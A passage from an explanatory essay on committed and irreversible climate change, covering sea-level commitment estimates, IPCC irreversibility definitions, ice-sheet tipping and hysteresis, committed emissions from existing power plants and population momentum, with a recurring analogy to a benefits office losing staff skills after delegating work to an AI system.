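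The IPCC used the same approach for 2100. A shaded column beside the ordinary projections includes the low-confidence processes, which raise the top of the range for very high emissions from about 1 metre to 1.6 metres. The IPCC also wrote a "storyline" describing how strong warming, early loss of ice shelves and widespread cliff collapse could cause an extreme rise by 2100, but did not give it a probability.

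In these cases, the low confidence is about timing. The IPCC has high confidence that the sea will eventually rise more than 1.02 metres, the top of its likely range for 2100 with very high emissions, in any scenario of further warming. It does not know whether this will take one century or many. Ice-cliff collapse makes a large difference to sea level in 2300 but apparently little difference several thousand years from now, because the same ice melts in the end. The benefits office could be in a similar position. If it trains nobody, it will certainly run out of assessors, but the year depends on when people retire.

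The more recent *Sea Level Emulator Intercomparison Project (SLEIP) Phase 1* (Nauels, Möller and colleagues, 2026) does not keep the two kinds of result apart. It compares seven sea-level emulators run with the same temperatures. One emulator has seven variants, so there are 13 sets of results, though not all of them extend to 2300. Each combined range runs from the lowest 17th percentile of any emulator to the highest 83rd percentile. For emissions similar to those under current policies, the range for 2300 is 0.97 to 11 metres, and the medians average 2.08 metres. The upper end is 11 metres because the range includes variants with ice-cliff collapse. In a public review of the preprint, Marcus Sarofim (2026) notes that a single outlying model can set the range with this method, and asks whether a model that does poorly against observations should count.

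The seven emulators in the comparison give similar results for seawater expansion and for glaciers, but Nauels and colleagues attribute this largely to shared equations and to tuning on the same simulations. The emulators' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent models would be.

### Why the figure for past emissions fell by two thirds

In the 2019 study, the median rise by 2300 from emissions up to 2016 was 0.84 metres, with a likely range of 0.66 to 1.09. In the 2025 study, the median for emissions up to 2020 is 0.29 metres, with a likely range of 0.20 to 0.41. The two ranges do not overlap, although both studies had the same lead researcher and used successive versions of the same model. The published details are enough to roughly explain the 55-centimetre difference between the medians.

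| Difference between the 2019 and 2025 studies | Approximate effect on the 2300 median |
|---|---|
| Four more years of emissions | +3 to +5 cm |
| Later baseline | −3 cm |
| Less water moved from land to sea | −13 cm |
| Everything else, chiefly the ice sheets | −42 to −44 cm |

The 2025 study includes emissions from 2016 to 2020 that the 2019 study leaves out. This should make its estimate higher, so the difference in scenarios doesn't explain the fall. The sea-level rise that each study gives for a year of emissions around that time indicates how large this effect is.

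Nauels and colleagues measured the rise from the 1986–2005 average in their 2019 paper and from the 1995–2014 average in their 2025 paper. The midpoints of these periods are nine years apart, and the sea was rising by about 3 millimetres a year, so the change of baseline shifts the estimates by only about 3 centimetres.

Water that people move from land to sea matters more. The 2019 study included 21 centimetres of it by 2300, because the researchers extended the trend from the end of this century. For the 2025 study, they revised the term to match the IPCC's assessment of 5 to 10 centimetres. A quarter of the original 0.84 metres therefore did not come from greenhouse-gas emissions, although the IPCC presented the range as the effect of past emissions.

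The last row is what remains after subtracting the others, so it includes their errors. It also combines several changes that the published figures do not separate. For the 2025 study, Nauels and colleagues recalibrated both ice sheets, used a newer version of the climate model and reported lower results than before for low emissions generally. The older study also held the heating effect of greenhouse gases constant from 2100 to 2300. That makes a zero-emissions scenario close to a constant-concentration one for those two centuries, and probably raised the older figure.

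Recalibrating the Antarctic component probably explains much of the fall, as a test in the 2019 study had already suggested. When the researchers replaced their usual Antarctic component with one based on simulations by DeConto and Pollard, which include ice-cliff collapse, the median commitment went down. This happened because in some of those simulations Antarctica loses no ice before 2300 if emissions fall fast enough. For the 2025 study, they tuned the Antarctic component to a later reworking of the same simulations, using only the runs without cliff collapse.

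The IPCC chapter contained a sign that the 2019 range was too high. Its assessed range for sea-level rise in 2300 starts at 0.6 metres on a low-emissions pathway, in which emissions continue for decades, but the range it quoted for emissions up to 2016 alone starts at 0.7 metres. Past emissions cannot commit the world to more sea-level rise than past and future emissions together, so at least one of the models behind the two ranges must have been inaccurate.

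The 2025 estimate may in turn be too low. For the 1.5°C pathway with emissions up to 2090, its median is 0.44 metres, while the medians of the emulators in the 2026 comparison average 0.93 metres. Variants with cliff collapse and expert opinion raise that average, but the gap is wide. As of 2026, it is reasonable to treat 0.29 metres as the best available figure for past emissions and to expect it to change again, more probably up than down.

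The estimated effect of additional emissions changed less than the estimated total. In the 2019 study, each year of emissions after 2016 adds about 1.4 centimetres to sea level in 2300. In the 2025 study, each year after 2020 adds about 0.8 centimetres, which is about 40 per cent less, while the total fell by 65 per cent. A first estimate of committed skill loss in an office would probably be less reliable than the 2019 sea-level figure, because nobody has a century of records to calibrate it against. That estimate would be more useful if it included the effect of one more year of delegation alongside the total, and listed every component so that others could trace later revisions.

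### Dividing the commitment among countries

The 2019 study also divided the commitment among the five largest emitters. For each one, Nauels and colleagues removed its emissions from their pathway of pledges up to 2030, reran the model and attributed the difference to that country. They did this for emissions from 1991, the year after the first IPCC report, and from 2016, after the Paris Agreement. The table gives the median rise in 2300, in centimetres.

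| Emitter | Emissions 1991–2030 | Emissions 2016–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| United States | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| European Union | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| India | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Russia | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| All five together | 26.2 | 11.8 |

Emissions from all countries between 2016 and 2030 add about 20 centimetres, a fifth of the 1.05 metres the study gives for everything up to 2030. The five emitters account for 11.8 of those 20 centimetres, more than half. Because each share is a difference between two runs, the error in land water cancels out. The ice-sheet changes do not cancel, so the shares would probably be smaller in the 2025 model. If they shrank in proportion to the effect of a year's emissions, the five emitters' share would be nearer 7 centimetres.

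The five countries' separate shares add up almost exactly to the result of removing all five at once, because the model's response over such amounts is close to proportional. They would not add up if the response had a threshold. For example, if a benefits office needs two of its three experienced trainers to keep its training scheme open, and two managers each let one go, undoing either decision would have saved the scheme. By the method used for countries, each manager is responsible for the whole loss, and the shares add up to 200 per cent.

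### Checks against past climates and present ice

Evidence from past warm periods can be used to check the long-term figures without relying on an emulator. During the Last Interglacial, about 125,000 years ago, the world was 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than in 1850–1900, and the sea was probably 5 to 10 metres higher than today. This fits the IPCC's estimate of 6 to 7 metres after 10,000 years for 1.5°C of warming. In the middle of the Pliocene, about three million years ago, the world was 2.5 to 4°C warmer and the sea was 5 to 25 metres higher, which also fits. About 50 million years ago, the world was 10 to 18°C warmer, there were no ice sheets, and the sea was 70 to 76 metres higher.

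These checks are limited because the Earth's orbit was different in past warm periods, and the poles did not warm in the same proportion to the rest of the planet. The Pliocene range of 5 to 25 metres is wide enough to fit almost any projection, and the IPCC calls such reconstructions a weak constraint on the models. They also test the eventual sea level and don't show how much of the rise happens by 2300, so they cannot be used to choose between 0.84 and 0.29 metres.

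The present state of the ice provides another check that does not require projecting future climate. An ice sheet is in balance only if the area where snow survives the summer is large enough to replace what melts lower down. In *Greenland ice sheet climate disequilibrium and committed sea-level rise*, Box and colleagues (2022) compared Greenland's average area for 2000–2019 with the area it would need for balance. They found that the ice sheet must lose 3.3 per cent of its volume to restore the balance, raising sea level by at least 27 centimetres. If every year were like 2012, when melting was exceptionally strong, the rise would be 78 centimetres.

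Zekollari and colleagues (2025) did something similar for the world's glaciers in *Glacier preservation doubled by limiting warming to 1.5°C versus 2.7°C*. They ran eight glacier models with the temperature held at its present level until the glaciers stopped shrinking. The modelled glaciers lost 39 per cent of their 2020 mass, which raises sea level by about 11 centimetres.

Box and colleagues' estimate of 27 centimetres from Greenland alone is close to the 29 centimetres that Nauels and colleagues find for all sources by 2300. The two results are compatible because Box and colleagues' method does not date the ice loss, much of which may come after 2300. Box and colleagues also assume that the recent climate persists, whereas the world cools slightly in the zero-emissions scenario. Still, the Greenland result suggests that 29 centimetres is only the early part of the rise already committed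 by past emissions.

The emulators can be tested more directly against recent measurements of sea level. From 2006 to 2025 the sea rose by about 3.67 millimetres a year. The emulators in the 2026 comparison average 3.82, and MAGICC, the model behind the 0.29 metres, gives 3.41. Nauels and colleagues report an uncertainty of 2.47 millimetres either way on the measured rate, a range so wide that nearly every model would fall within it. Sarofim suspects a misprint, since the source they cite gives a range of 3.42 to 3.92, which would put MAGICC just below it. A small shortfall over twenty years does not show that MAGICC's figure for 2300 is too low, but, like the other emulators' results, it suggests that it may be.

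Detailed ice-sheet models simulate the flow of ice itself. The International Cryosphere Climate Initiative (ICCI), a network that follows research on ice and snow, summarises a comparison of 16 such models in *Today's Policies Determine the Rate of Sea Level Rise from Antarctica* (2024). The comparison found that with high emissions Antarctica could add up to 28 centimetres to sea level by 2100. If its ice shelves collapse, it could add up to 1.7 metres by 2200. ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) summarises an April 2026 paper, which argues that projections may be too low because ice-sheet models cannot adequately capture some processes. The paper also finds that observed sea level is following the pathways for intermediate to high emissions.

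### The seventh assessment

The IPCC has begun its seventh assessment. According to the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026), authors first met in Paris in December 2025, and the physical climate science group completed a preliminary draft of its ten chapters in February 2026. Other IPCC authors and invited experts had until early April to comment, before a second meeting planned for later that month in Santiago.

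One of the ten chapters covers abrupt changes, unlikely but damaging events and critical thresholds, including tipping points, which were spread over many chapters in the sixth assessment. The IPCC and the World Climate Research Programme held a workshop in Paris just before the authors' first meeting, partly to agree on definitions, because researchers had been using the terms inconsistently. The authors will also have emulator results for 2300 on pathways that the 2021 assessment did not project that far, including the one that resembles current policies. Until they publish, the range in the IPCC's latest full assessment for the rise that past emissions will cause by 2300 is still 0.7 to 1.1 metres.

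## What makes a change irreversible in climate assessment

A commitment figure gives the size of a change still to come. The IPCC treats whether that change could later be undone as a separate question, with its own definition and table of results.

### The definition and its earlier version

In the IPCC's sixth assessment, a "perturbed state of a dynamical system" is irreversible on a given timescale if recovery from it "due to natural processes takes substantially longer than the timescale of interest" (glossary in *Changes to the underlying scientific-technical assessment*, 2021). A perturbed state is one that something has pushed the system into, such as the reduced size of an ice sheet after a century of warming. The timescale of interest is the period that matters to whoever is asking.

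The fifth assessment used a different comparison. In the IPCC's *Annex III Glossary* (2018), a state is irreversible if recovery takes "significantly longer than the time it takes for the system to reach" it. The rise in carbon dioxide meets that test, because people have raised its concentration in about two centuries, and 15 to 40 per cent of any amount they emit stays in the air for more than 1,000 years. The fifth assessment accordingly concluded that most aspects of the climate change caused by carbon dioxide are irreversible. The World's *The climate word of the day is ‘irreversible’* (2014) quoted that passage to explain the word to the public.

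The two tests can give opposite results. In *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, from June 2026, researchers simulated how meltwater weakens the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm surface water north. When they reset the meltwater, the weakening it had caused shrank from 2.7 to 0.7 million cubic metres of water a second over 200 years. They had applied the meltwater for more than 200 years, so recovery was not much slower than onset. Using a definition close to the fifth assessment's, they did not count the change as irreversible. Under the sixth assessment's test, a government that plans 50 years ahead would have to call the same weakening irreversible.

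The two tests disagree in the opposite way about the benefits office. Its managers can close the training scheme in an afternoon, and rebuilding it might take five years. By the fifth assessment's test, the closure is irreversible because recovery takes far longer than the damage did. By the sixth assessment's test, it is irreversible for a claimant whose rent is due this month but reversible for a ministry that plans twenty years ahead. The newer test seems better to borrow because anyone applying it must first choose a timescale.

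A geologist and a city planner can disagree about whether the same ice loss is irreversible and both be right, because they work on different timescales. Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers drain about a third of the West Antarctic ice sheet into the Amundsen Sea. According to *Repeated loss of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet’s Amundsen Sea sector*, a study from November 2026, that sector lost its ice several times during earlier warm periods. The ice is there today, so it grew back each time. The loss is reversible for a geologist who studies hundreds of thousands of years, but irreversible for a planner whose sea wall has to last a century, because the ice takes many thousands of years to return.

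Both definitions count only recovery by natural processes. That makes sense for an ice sheet, which regrows if the climate allows it. But an office that has lost its assessors recovers only if someone pays to train new ones. A recovery time for delegated work therefore means little unless it is reported with the amount of effort it assumes.

### Abrupt change and reversible change

The IPCC assesses how fast a change could happen separately from whether it would reverse. It calls a large-scale climate change abrupt if it happens over a few decades or less, lasts at least a few decades and has substantial effects on people or nature. In the fourth chapter of its sixth assessment, the IPCC judged fifteen parts of the Earth system on both abruptness and reversibility. The table gives these judgements, with confidence levels in brackets. Forcing means whatever drives the change, chiefly greenhouse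 gases.

| Component | Could it change abruptly? | What happens if the forcing reverses? |
|---|---|---|
| Global monsoon | Yes, if the Atlantic circulation collapses (medium) | Reverses within years to decades (medium) |
| Tropical forest | Yes (low) | Irreversible for several decades (medium) |
| Northern (boreal) forest | Yes (low) | Irreversible for several decades (medium) |
| Carbon in frozen ground | Yes (high) | Irreversible for centuries (high) |
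| Arctic sea ice, summer | No (high) | Reverses within years to decades (high) |
| Arctic sea ice, winter | Yes (high) | Reverses within years to decades (high) |
| Antarctic sea ice | Yes (low) | Unknown (low) |
| Greenland ice sheet | No (high) | Irreversible for millennia (high) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet and shelves | Yes (high) | Irreversible for decades to millennia (high) |
| Ocean heat content | No (high) | Irreversible for centuries (very high) |
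| Global sea level | Yes (high) | Irreversible for centuries (very high) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | Yes (medium) | Reverses within centuries (high) |
| Southern Ocean overturning circulation | Yes (medium) | Reverses within decades to centuries (low) |
| Ocean acidification | Yes (high) | Reverses at the surface, irreversible at depth for centuries to millennia (very high) |
| Loss of oxygen from the ocean | Yes (high) | Reverses at the surface, irreversible at depth for centuries to millennia (medium) |

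A slow change can be harder to undo than an abrupt one. Arctic winter sea ice could vanish abruptly but would return within decades of cooling, whereas Greenland would lose its ice gradually and stay without it for millennia. A risk register that ranked dangers by how suddenly they happen would wrongly place the loss of sea ice above the loss of Greenland's ice.

The durations in the last column matter more than the words "reverses" and "irreversible". The Atlantic circulation "reverses within centuries" and ocean heat is "irreversible for centuries", but the two periods could be equally long. The IPCC set no single timescale of interest for the table, so readers have to compare each duration with the timescale that matters to them.

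Much of the evidence comes from simulations in which carbon dioxide rises by 1 per cent a year and then falls at the same rate. As it falls, changes in surface temperature, rainfall, snow cover and Arctic sea ice reverse with a lag of a few years to decades. The results for abrupt change are weaker. One review of thirteen regional mechanisms found little consistency among the models, and the IPCC notes that models may be too stable, since abrupt changes in past climates are hard to reconcile with them.

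### Greenland and the melt-elevation feedback

Greenland's ice sheet takes a long time to recover because melting lowers its surface into warmer air, where it melts faster. Researchers call this the melt-elevation feedback. The middle of the ice sheet stands about three kilometres above the sea, and air gets colder with height. If the air warms by 6°C for each kilometre of descent, a surface that has sunk by 500 metres sits in air 3°C warmer without any further change in the climate. *Monitoring the Multiple Stages of Climate Tipping Systems from Space* notes that this feedback may have driven a collapse of the Greenland ice sheet in the past.

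Below a threshold level of warming, the ice sheet shrinks a little and then stabilizes. Above it, the ice sheet keeps shrinking until most of the ice has gone. Cooling to just under the threshold does not bring the ice back, because snow now falls on low, warm ground and melts every summer. The temperature has to drop further before snow survives. This gap between the temperature at which the ice is lost and the lower one at which it can return is called hysteresis.

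*A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) describes Greenland with one equation, taken from a simpler climate model:

V′ = −V³ + a₂V² + a₁V + s·δT + a₀

V is the fraction of the ice that remains, V′ is the rate at which it changes, and δT is the warming above the pre-industrial temperature. The other letters are constants, and s is negative because warming removes ice. The ice sheet's size is constant when V′ is zero. At some temperatures the equation has two stable sizes, one large and one small, and which one the ice sheet has depends on its history. When the constants are fitted to a detailed ice-sheet model, the large stable size disappears at 1.52°C of warming.

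In an invented example with a₂ = 1.65, a₁ = −0.7875, s = −0.032 and a₀ = 0.1324, the melting threshold is 1.5°C and the regrowth threshold is 0.5°C. The table shows how much ice remains if the temperature changes slowly enough for the ice to keep up.

| Warming | Ice left as the world warms | Ice left as it cools again |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 99% | 99% |
| 0.6°C | 94% | 28% |
| 1.0°C | 90% | 20% |
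| 1.4°C | 82% | 16% |
| 2.0°C | 11% | 11% |

At 1°C of warming, the ice sheet can hold either 90 or 20 per cent of its ice, so temperature alone does not determine how much ice it holds.

Detailed models broadly agree on the warming threshold for losing the Greenland ice sheet. Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues (2023) ran two independent ice-sheet models in *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet*. One lost the ice sheet abruptly above 1.7°C and the other above 2.3°C. Gutiérrez-González and co-authors (2026) put the threshold between 1.5 and 2°C, and found hysteresis at every temperature from ice-age cold to the warmth expected in coming centuries. Some published estimates are as high as 3.4°C. Global warming has reached about 1.3°C, close to the lower estimates.

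The existence of a threshold is much better established than the amount of cooling that would restore the ice, because the models disagree more about regrowth. In one of Bochow and colleagues' two models, the ice sheet always regrew to the size it would have had at the same temperature without the earlier loss. In the other, it failed to regrow at temperatures up to about half a degree below the threshold. The first model also had stable states with about 50 to 90 per cent of today's ice, partly because the bedrock rises once the weight of ice is gone and lifts the surface back into colder air. In one run, the ice sheet lost 40 per cent of its volume and then recovered to about 75 per cent of today's. The second model had no such intermediate states. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Stability of the Greenland Ice Sheet* (2026) reports several stable states in a model that couples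 the ice sheet to the whole climate system, but the institute's researchers have not yet worked out at which temperatures Greenland would move between them.

Crossing the threshold commits the sea to a large rise long before that rise happens. *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (2016) discusses a model in which 1.6°C of warming eventually removes all but about 15 per cent of Greenland's ice and raises the sea by some 6 metres. The ice sheet can lose ice only as fast as its margins release it, so the gap between the committed and the realised rise could last for millennia, especially if the warming is only just above the threshold.

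### Retreating glaciers in West Antarctica

In West Antarctica the shape of the ground matters most. *The Ronne Ice Shelf survived the last interglacial* explains that about 80 per cent of the ice sheet rests on rock below sea level, and that in many places the rock slopes downwards inland. A glacier's grounding line is where it leaves the rock and starts to float. When warm water pushes this line back down the slope, it reaches thicker ice. Thicker ice flows out faster, so the glacier thins and the line retreats again. The retreat slows when the line reaches ground that rises inland.

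Winkelmann, Garbe and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping tipping risks from Antarctic ice basins under global warming*, looked for thresholds in each of Antarctica's 18 drainage basins. They warmed a model ice sheet by one degree every 10,000 years, slowly enough for the ice to stay close to balance, and held the temperature at each full degree for at least 20,000 years. Some basins lost ice steadily as the temperature rose, while others barely changed over several degrees and then lost nearly all their ice within one or two more.

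The Thwaites and Pine Island basin had one of the lowest thresholds, below 1°C of warming. Past it, the basin eventually lost about 70 per cent of its ice that counts towards sea level, enough to raise the sea by 0.9 metres. At 1 to 2°C, West Antarctica as a whole lost about 40 per cent of such ice, or 2.1 metres. Winkelmann and colleagues say that the ice sheet would probably not regrow to its modern extent unless temperatures fell at least one degree below the pre-industrial level. That is at least two degrees cooler than the temperatures at which the 40 per cent was lost.

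These results are not forecasts, because the experiment left out ice-cliff collapse and started from an ice sheet in balance with the pre-industrial climate. The real ice sheet is probably no longer in that balance. Changing the model's settings moved the thresholds by less than about a degree, but even a shift that small matters a good deal for a basin whose threshold is near today's temperature.

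Researchers disagree about whether the Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers have already passed the point of no return. *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets*, a review from May 2025, cites an analysis in which the present retreat is not yet irreversible. The same line of work finds that the retreat will become irreversible if today's climate persists, adding 2.7 to 3.5 metres to sea level over millennia. In other simulations, some glaciers kept losing ice even after researchers reduced melting from below to zero, which implies that these glaciers may have already tipped. Cooling the water might still prevent the loss under the first view, but it has almost no chance of doing so under the second.

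Simulations of the distant past also provide evidence on regrowth. For *Sequence of abrupt transitions in Antarctic drainage basins*, published in November 2025, researchers warmed and cooled the climate in six versions of a model, using small steps that each lasted 20,000 years. In all six, West Antarctica's basins lost and regained ice in sudden jumps. When the climate cooled after a warm period in which West Antarctica was largely free of ice, the Ross and Ronne basins refilled first.

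### Exceeding a warming limit for a while

In an overshoot pathway, warming exceeds a limit, such as 1.5°C, and later returns to it. In most of the IPCC's overshoot pathways, warming stays above the limit for one to several decades. In its lowest-emissions pathway, SSP1-1.9, warming more likely than not exceeds 1.5°C by no more than 0.1°C.

Temporarily higher emissions have little lasting effect on the parts of the climate that respond quickly. The IPCC compared a pathway in which emissions stay high before falling steeply with one in which they fall early. After 2150, temperatures on the two pathways differed by less than about 0.25°C, and Arctic sea ice was indistinguishable. On the early-cuts pathway, Arctic sea ice partly recovers by 2300, and in one model it recovers almost completely.

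For an ice sheet, how long the temperature stays above the threshold matters as much as how far it rises above it. Crossing the threshold does not by itself make the loss of Greenland's ice sheet inevitable, because the ice takes millennia to respond and the temperature may fall back in the meantime. Bochow and colleagues simulated warming until 2100 in two models, followed by cooling over periods of 100 to 10,000 years. When the temperature fell to 1.5°C or lower by 2200, Greenland's long-term contribution to sea level stayed under 1 metre in both models, even after a peak of 6°C. The ice sheet's final size depended on the temperature after cooling, not the peak.

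Greenland lost much more ice when cooling was slower. In runs that returned to 0.5°C above pre-industrial, it added about half a metre to sea level at most if the cooling took less than 500 years, and under 1.25 metres if it took 1,000. When the cooling took more than 5,000 years, the whole ice sheet could melt first, adding about 7 metres. In all these runs the ice had returned to nearly its present volume by the end of the simulation, 100,000 years later, but a coastal city would have been under water for much of that time.

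*Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt* (October 2026) calls the same kind of loss irreversible. In its simulations, the Atlantic circulation recovered as the world cooled, but Greenland kept losing ice. By the time the temperature returned to its pre-industrial level, Greenland's ice loss had committed the world to between 0.2 and 5 metres of sea-level rise, depending on peak warming, which ranged from 1.5 to 7°C. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because the other study's simulations ran for 100,000 years, while this result describes the point at which the temperature had just returned to its pre-industrial level.

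The reassuring runs also assume very fast cooling. Temperatures roughly level off when emissions stop, so lowering them by several degrees within a century would require removing much of the carbon dioxide that caused the warming. Small overshoots look far more manageable than a peak of 6°C.

### Shrinking a commitment and reversing a rise

The IPCC reviewed the few studies of measures to cool the planet or hold back the ice in its sea-level chapter. It judged that these measures may reduce the sea-level rise that is committed but has not yet happened, but are ineffective at reversing sea-level rise. It has low confidence in both judgements because the evidence is limited.

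Three kinds of intervention might limit or reverse ice loss. The first is removing carbon dioxide from the air. In one study, a rapid return to the pre-industrial concentration did little to regrow Antarctica's ice, though other work suggests that it may reduce committed sea-level rise over many millennia. The second is reflecting sunlight. In simulations, using this method to return Greenland to its pre-industrial temperature stops the ice loss but produces hardly any regrowth. The third is raising the sea floor under ice shelves or piling huge amounts of snow on them, which could interrupt the retreat of West Antarctic glaciers.

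Even if the carbon dioxide concentration returned to its earlier level, the warmed ocean would take more than a millennium to begin contracting, because heat leaves the deep water so slowly.

The equation for delayed sea-level rise shows the difference between reducing future rise and reversing past rise. In the invented example used earlier, with a final rise S* of 3 metres and a response time of 1,000 years, the sea has risen 0.87 metres by 2300. If people then lower S* to 1 metre, the sea rises another 0.13 metres instead of 2.13. This removes most of the committed rise but reverses none of the rise that has already happened. To make the sea fall, they have to lower S* below 0.87 metres. With S* at 0.5 metres, the sea drops by only about 3.5 centimetres in the following century.

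The equation is optimistic because it leaves out hysteresis. Ice does not return as readily as it is lost, and once an ice sheet has passed its threshold, modest cooling may not lower S* at all.

### Four cases

"Committed" and "irreversible" therefore mean different things. Greenland's ice loss is committed if the temperature stays above the threshold, but cooling in time would avoid it.

| Case | Climate example | Why it belongs there |
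|---|---|---|
| Committed and irreversible | Expansion of the deep ocean as it takes up heat | Continues after emissions stop, and needs over a millennium to turn round even if carbon dioxide returns to its old level |
| Committed but avoidable | Loss of Greenland's ice after warming crosses the threshold | Goes ahead if the warming lasts, but cooling within a few centuries prevents most of it |
| Realised and reversible | Shrinkage of Arctic summer sea ice | Has already happened, and the ice would return within years to decades of cooling |
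| Not yet committed | Loss of ice from the Cook, Ninnis and Mertz basin in East Antarctica | Starts at 2 to 3°C of warming and would add about 1.2 metres |

The 0.2 metres of sea-level rise between 1901 and 2018 fall outside all four because they have already happened and are irreversible for anyone alive today. The East Antarctic example depends on the model of Winkelmann and colleagues, and if the threshold were slightly lower than theirs, that basin would be much closer to being committed.

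The same distinctions apply to the benefits office. If its only expert on an old pension scheme retires next year and a successor would need five years to learn the rules, a gap of several years is committed. That gap is irreversible for pensioners who need a decision before the successor is trained. The loss of ordinary assessors by 2036 is committed only as long as the training scheme stays closed. Assessors who have become slow after a few months without practice may need only a refresher course. The appeals team has not handed any work to the AI system, so it has no committed loss, although its managers may be about to sign the contract.

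## Commitment calculated for power plants and populations

Researchers have calculated committed change for power stations, and demographers did the same for populations about forty years earlier. Both are closer analogies than ice for an office that relies on an AI system, because the outcome depends on people's choices. A coal-fired power station will burn coal next year only if its owner runs it and somebody buys the electricity, whereas the deep ocean will keep expanding whatever anyone decides.

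### Emissions still to come from existing equipment

Davis, Caldeira and Matthews (2010), in *Future CO2 emissions and climate change from existing energy infrastructure*, noted that researchers had so far quantified only the physical part of the warming commitment. They asked how much carbon dioxide the world's existing power stations, factories, vehicles and boilers would emit before they wore out. In their commitment scenario, nobody builds new equipment that burns fossil fuel, and existing equipment runs as usual to the end of its normal life.

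For a power station, the calculation is a single multiplication:

committed emissions = capacity × utilisation × 8,760 hours × emissions per unit of electricity × remaining lifetime

Capacity is the most power a station can deliver, and utilisation is the average share of that capacity it delivers over the 8,760 hours of a year. The remaining lifetime is the station's assumed lifetime minus its age. Researchers calculate the commitment for each station and add up the results.

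A hypothetical 1,000-megawatt coal-fired station runs at 53 per cent utilisation and emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, or about 4.2 million tonnes a year. If it is 11 years old and will last 40, it has 29 years left and a commitment of about 121 million tonnes. An identical station aged 33 has a commitment of only 29 million tonnes, although both emit the same amount this year.

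Coal fleets differ widely in age. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* that the average coal unit was 11.1 years old in China and 12.2 in India, but 32.8 in the European Union and 39.6 in the United States. China accounted for 41 per cent of the world's committed emissions. Committed emissions also depend on how long equipment lasts. Industry and road transport each emitted about 6 billion tonnes in 2018, but vehicles last roughly a third as long as factories. Industry's committed emissions were 162 billion tonnes, and those of all transport were 64 billion.

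### The totals and the carbon budget

The remaining carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. The table compares it with the main estimates, in billions of tonnes.

| Estimate | Existing equipment | With planned power plants | Comparison for 1.5°C | Comparison for 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and colleagues, from 2010 | 496 (282–701) | – | – | – |
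| Tong and colleagues, from 2018 | 658 (226–1,479) | 846 | 420–580 | 1,170–1,500 |
| IPCC, 2022 report, from 2018 | 660 (460–890) | 850 (600–1,100) | 510 (330–710) | 890 (640–1,160) |

The IPCC rounds Tong and colleagues' central estimates and gives narrower ranges. It compares them with total emissions up to net zero in modelled pathways that meet each limit, whereas Tong and colleagues compared theirs with remaining carbon budgets.

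In 2010, Davis and colleagues calculated that existing equipment would bring warming to 1.3°C, a fairly reassuring result. The world has now roughly reached that level, partly because people kept building more. Later studies found higher committed emissions, which the IPCC attributes to growth in fossil-fuel equipment. It notes that each year's additions still committed more emissions than that year's retirements removed.

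Two studies from 2019 with similar totals led to opposite headlines. Inside Climate News' *How Much Global Warming Is Fossil Fuel Infrastructure Locking In?* describes a study by Smith and colleagues, which gave a 64 per cent chance that existing equipment would not commit the world to passing 1.5°C if construction stopped at once. Their total, about 715 billion tonnes, was higher than that of Tong and colleagues. Their conclusion was more hopeful because their climate model assumed that people also cut other pollutants sharply, while Tong and colleagues compared their total with a published budget. The same committed emissions can therefore lead to quite different warming, depending on what else people do.

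The budget has shrunk considerably since then. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts it at 150 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, less than four years of emissions at the current rate. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) lists 1,055 billion for an even chance of staying below 2°C. The 658 billion tonnes expected from the equipment of 2018 can't be compared directly with the 150 billion, because that equipment has been running for eight years. If its emissions began at about 34 billion tonnes a year and fell steadily as it aged, it has emitted perhaps 220 to 250 billion tonnes so far. That would leave a little over 400 billion, nearly three times the 1.5°C budget, without counting anything built since 2018.

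### How much depends on the retirement age

Tong and colleagues assumed that power plants and industrial boilers last 40 years and light vehicles 15. They had plants already older than 40 retire at random over the following five years, which avoided a sudden drop in 2019. The coal units that had retired were only 35.9 years old on average, but that average leaves out the long-lived units still running, so it does not show that 40 is too high.

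Lengthening or shortening the lifetime by five years changes the total by 70 to 100 billion tonnes. The total falls to around 200 billion tonnes with lifetimes of 20 years and utilisation of 20 per cent, and rises to almost 1,500 billion with 60 years and 80 per cent. Tong and colleagues doubt that owners could recover their investment at the low end. But keeping emissions from existing equipment within the 1.5°C budget of the time would have required lifetimes under 25 years or utilisation under 30 per cent.

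Early retirement therefore cancels part of the commitment. If the invented 11-year-old station closes at 25 instead of 40, its commitment falls from 121 to 58 million tonnes. The IPCC cites a comparison of several models in which coal plants on 1.5°C pathways retire 30 years earlier than the historical average of 39. Actual pledges were much smaller. The early closures promised by members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance, a group committed to phasing out coal, would save 1.6 billion tonnes, about one 150th of what existing coal plants would still emit.

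Owners can also keep a plant and fit equipment that captures its carbon dioxide. They can't retrofit a plant they have closed, so adding the savings from closures and retrofits would count some of the same tonnes twice. *Technology interactions reshape the economics of China's coal power decarbonization* (2026) reports that a 30-year lifetime for Chinese coal plants considerably reduces the emissions that retrofits could avoid, so other low-carbon electricity has to make up the difference.

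### Population momentum

A population that has been growing fast keeps growing for decades after couples start having only enough children to replace themselves. Demographers call this population momentum. Espenshade, a sociologist at Princeton, compares it to a car that rolls on after the driver lets up on the accelerator.

In an invented population, everyone lives for exactly three periods of 25 years, and each couple has four children during the second period, so each generation is twice as large as the one before. In year 0, couples switch to having two children.

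| Year | Children | Parents | Grandparents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 700 |
| 25 | 400 | 400 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 75 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1,200 |

The number of children stops rising immediately, but the total population still grows by 71 per cent, because the large generation already born grows older and replaces much smaller ones.

Nathan Keyfitz, a demographer, published a general formula in 1971. He took a population that had been growing at a steady rate and supposed that fertility fell overnight to replacement level:

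M = (b × e₀) / (r × μ) × (R − 1) / R

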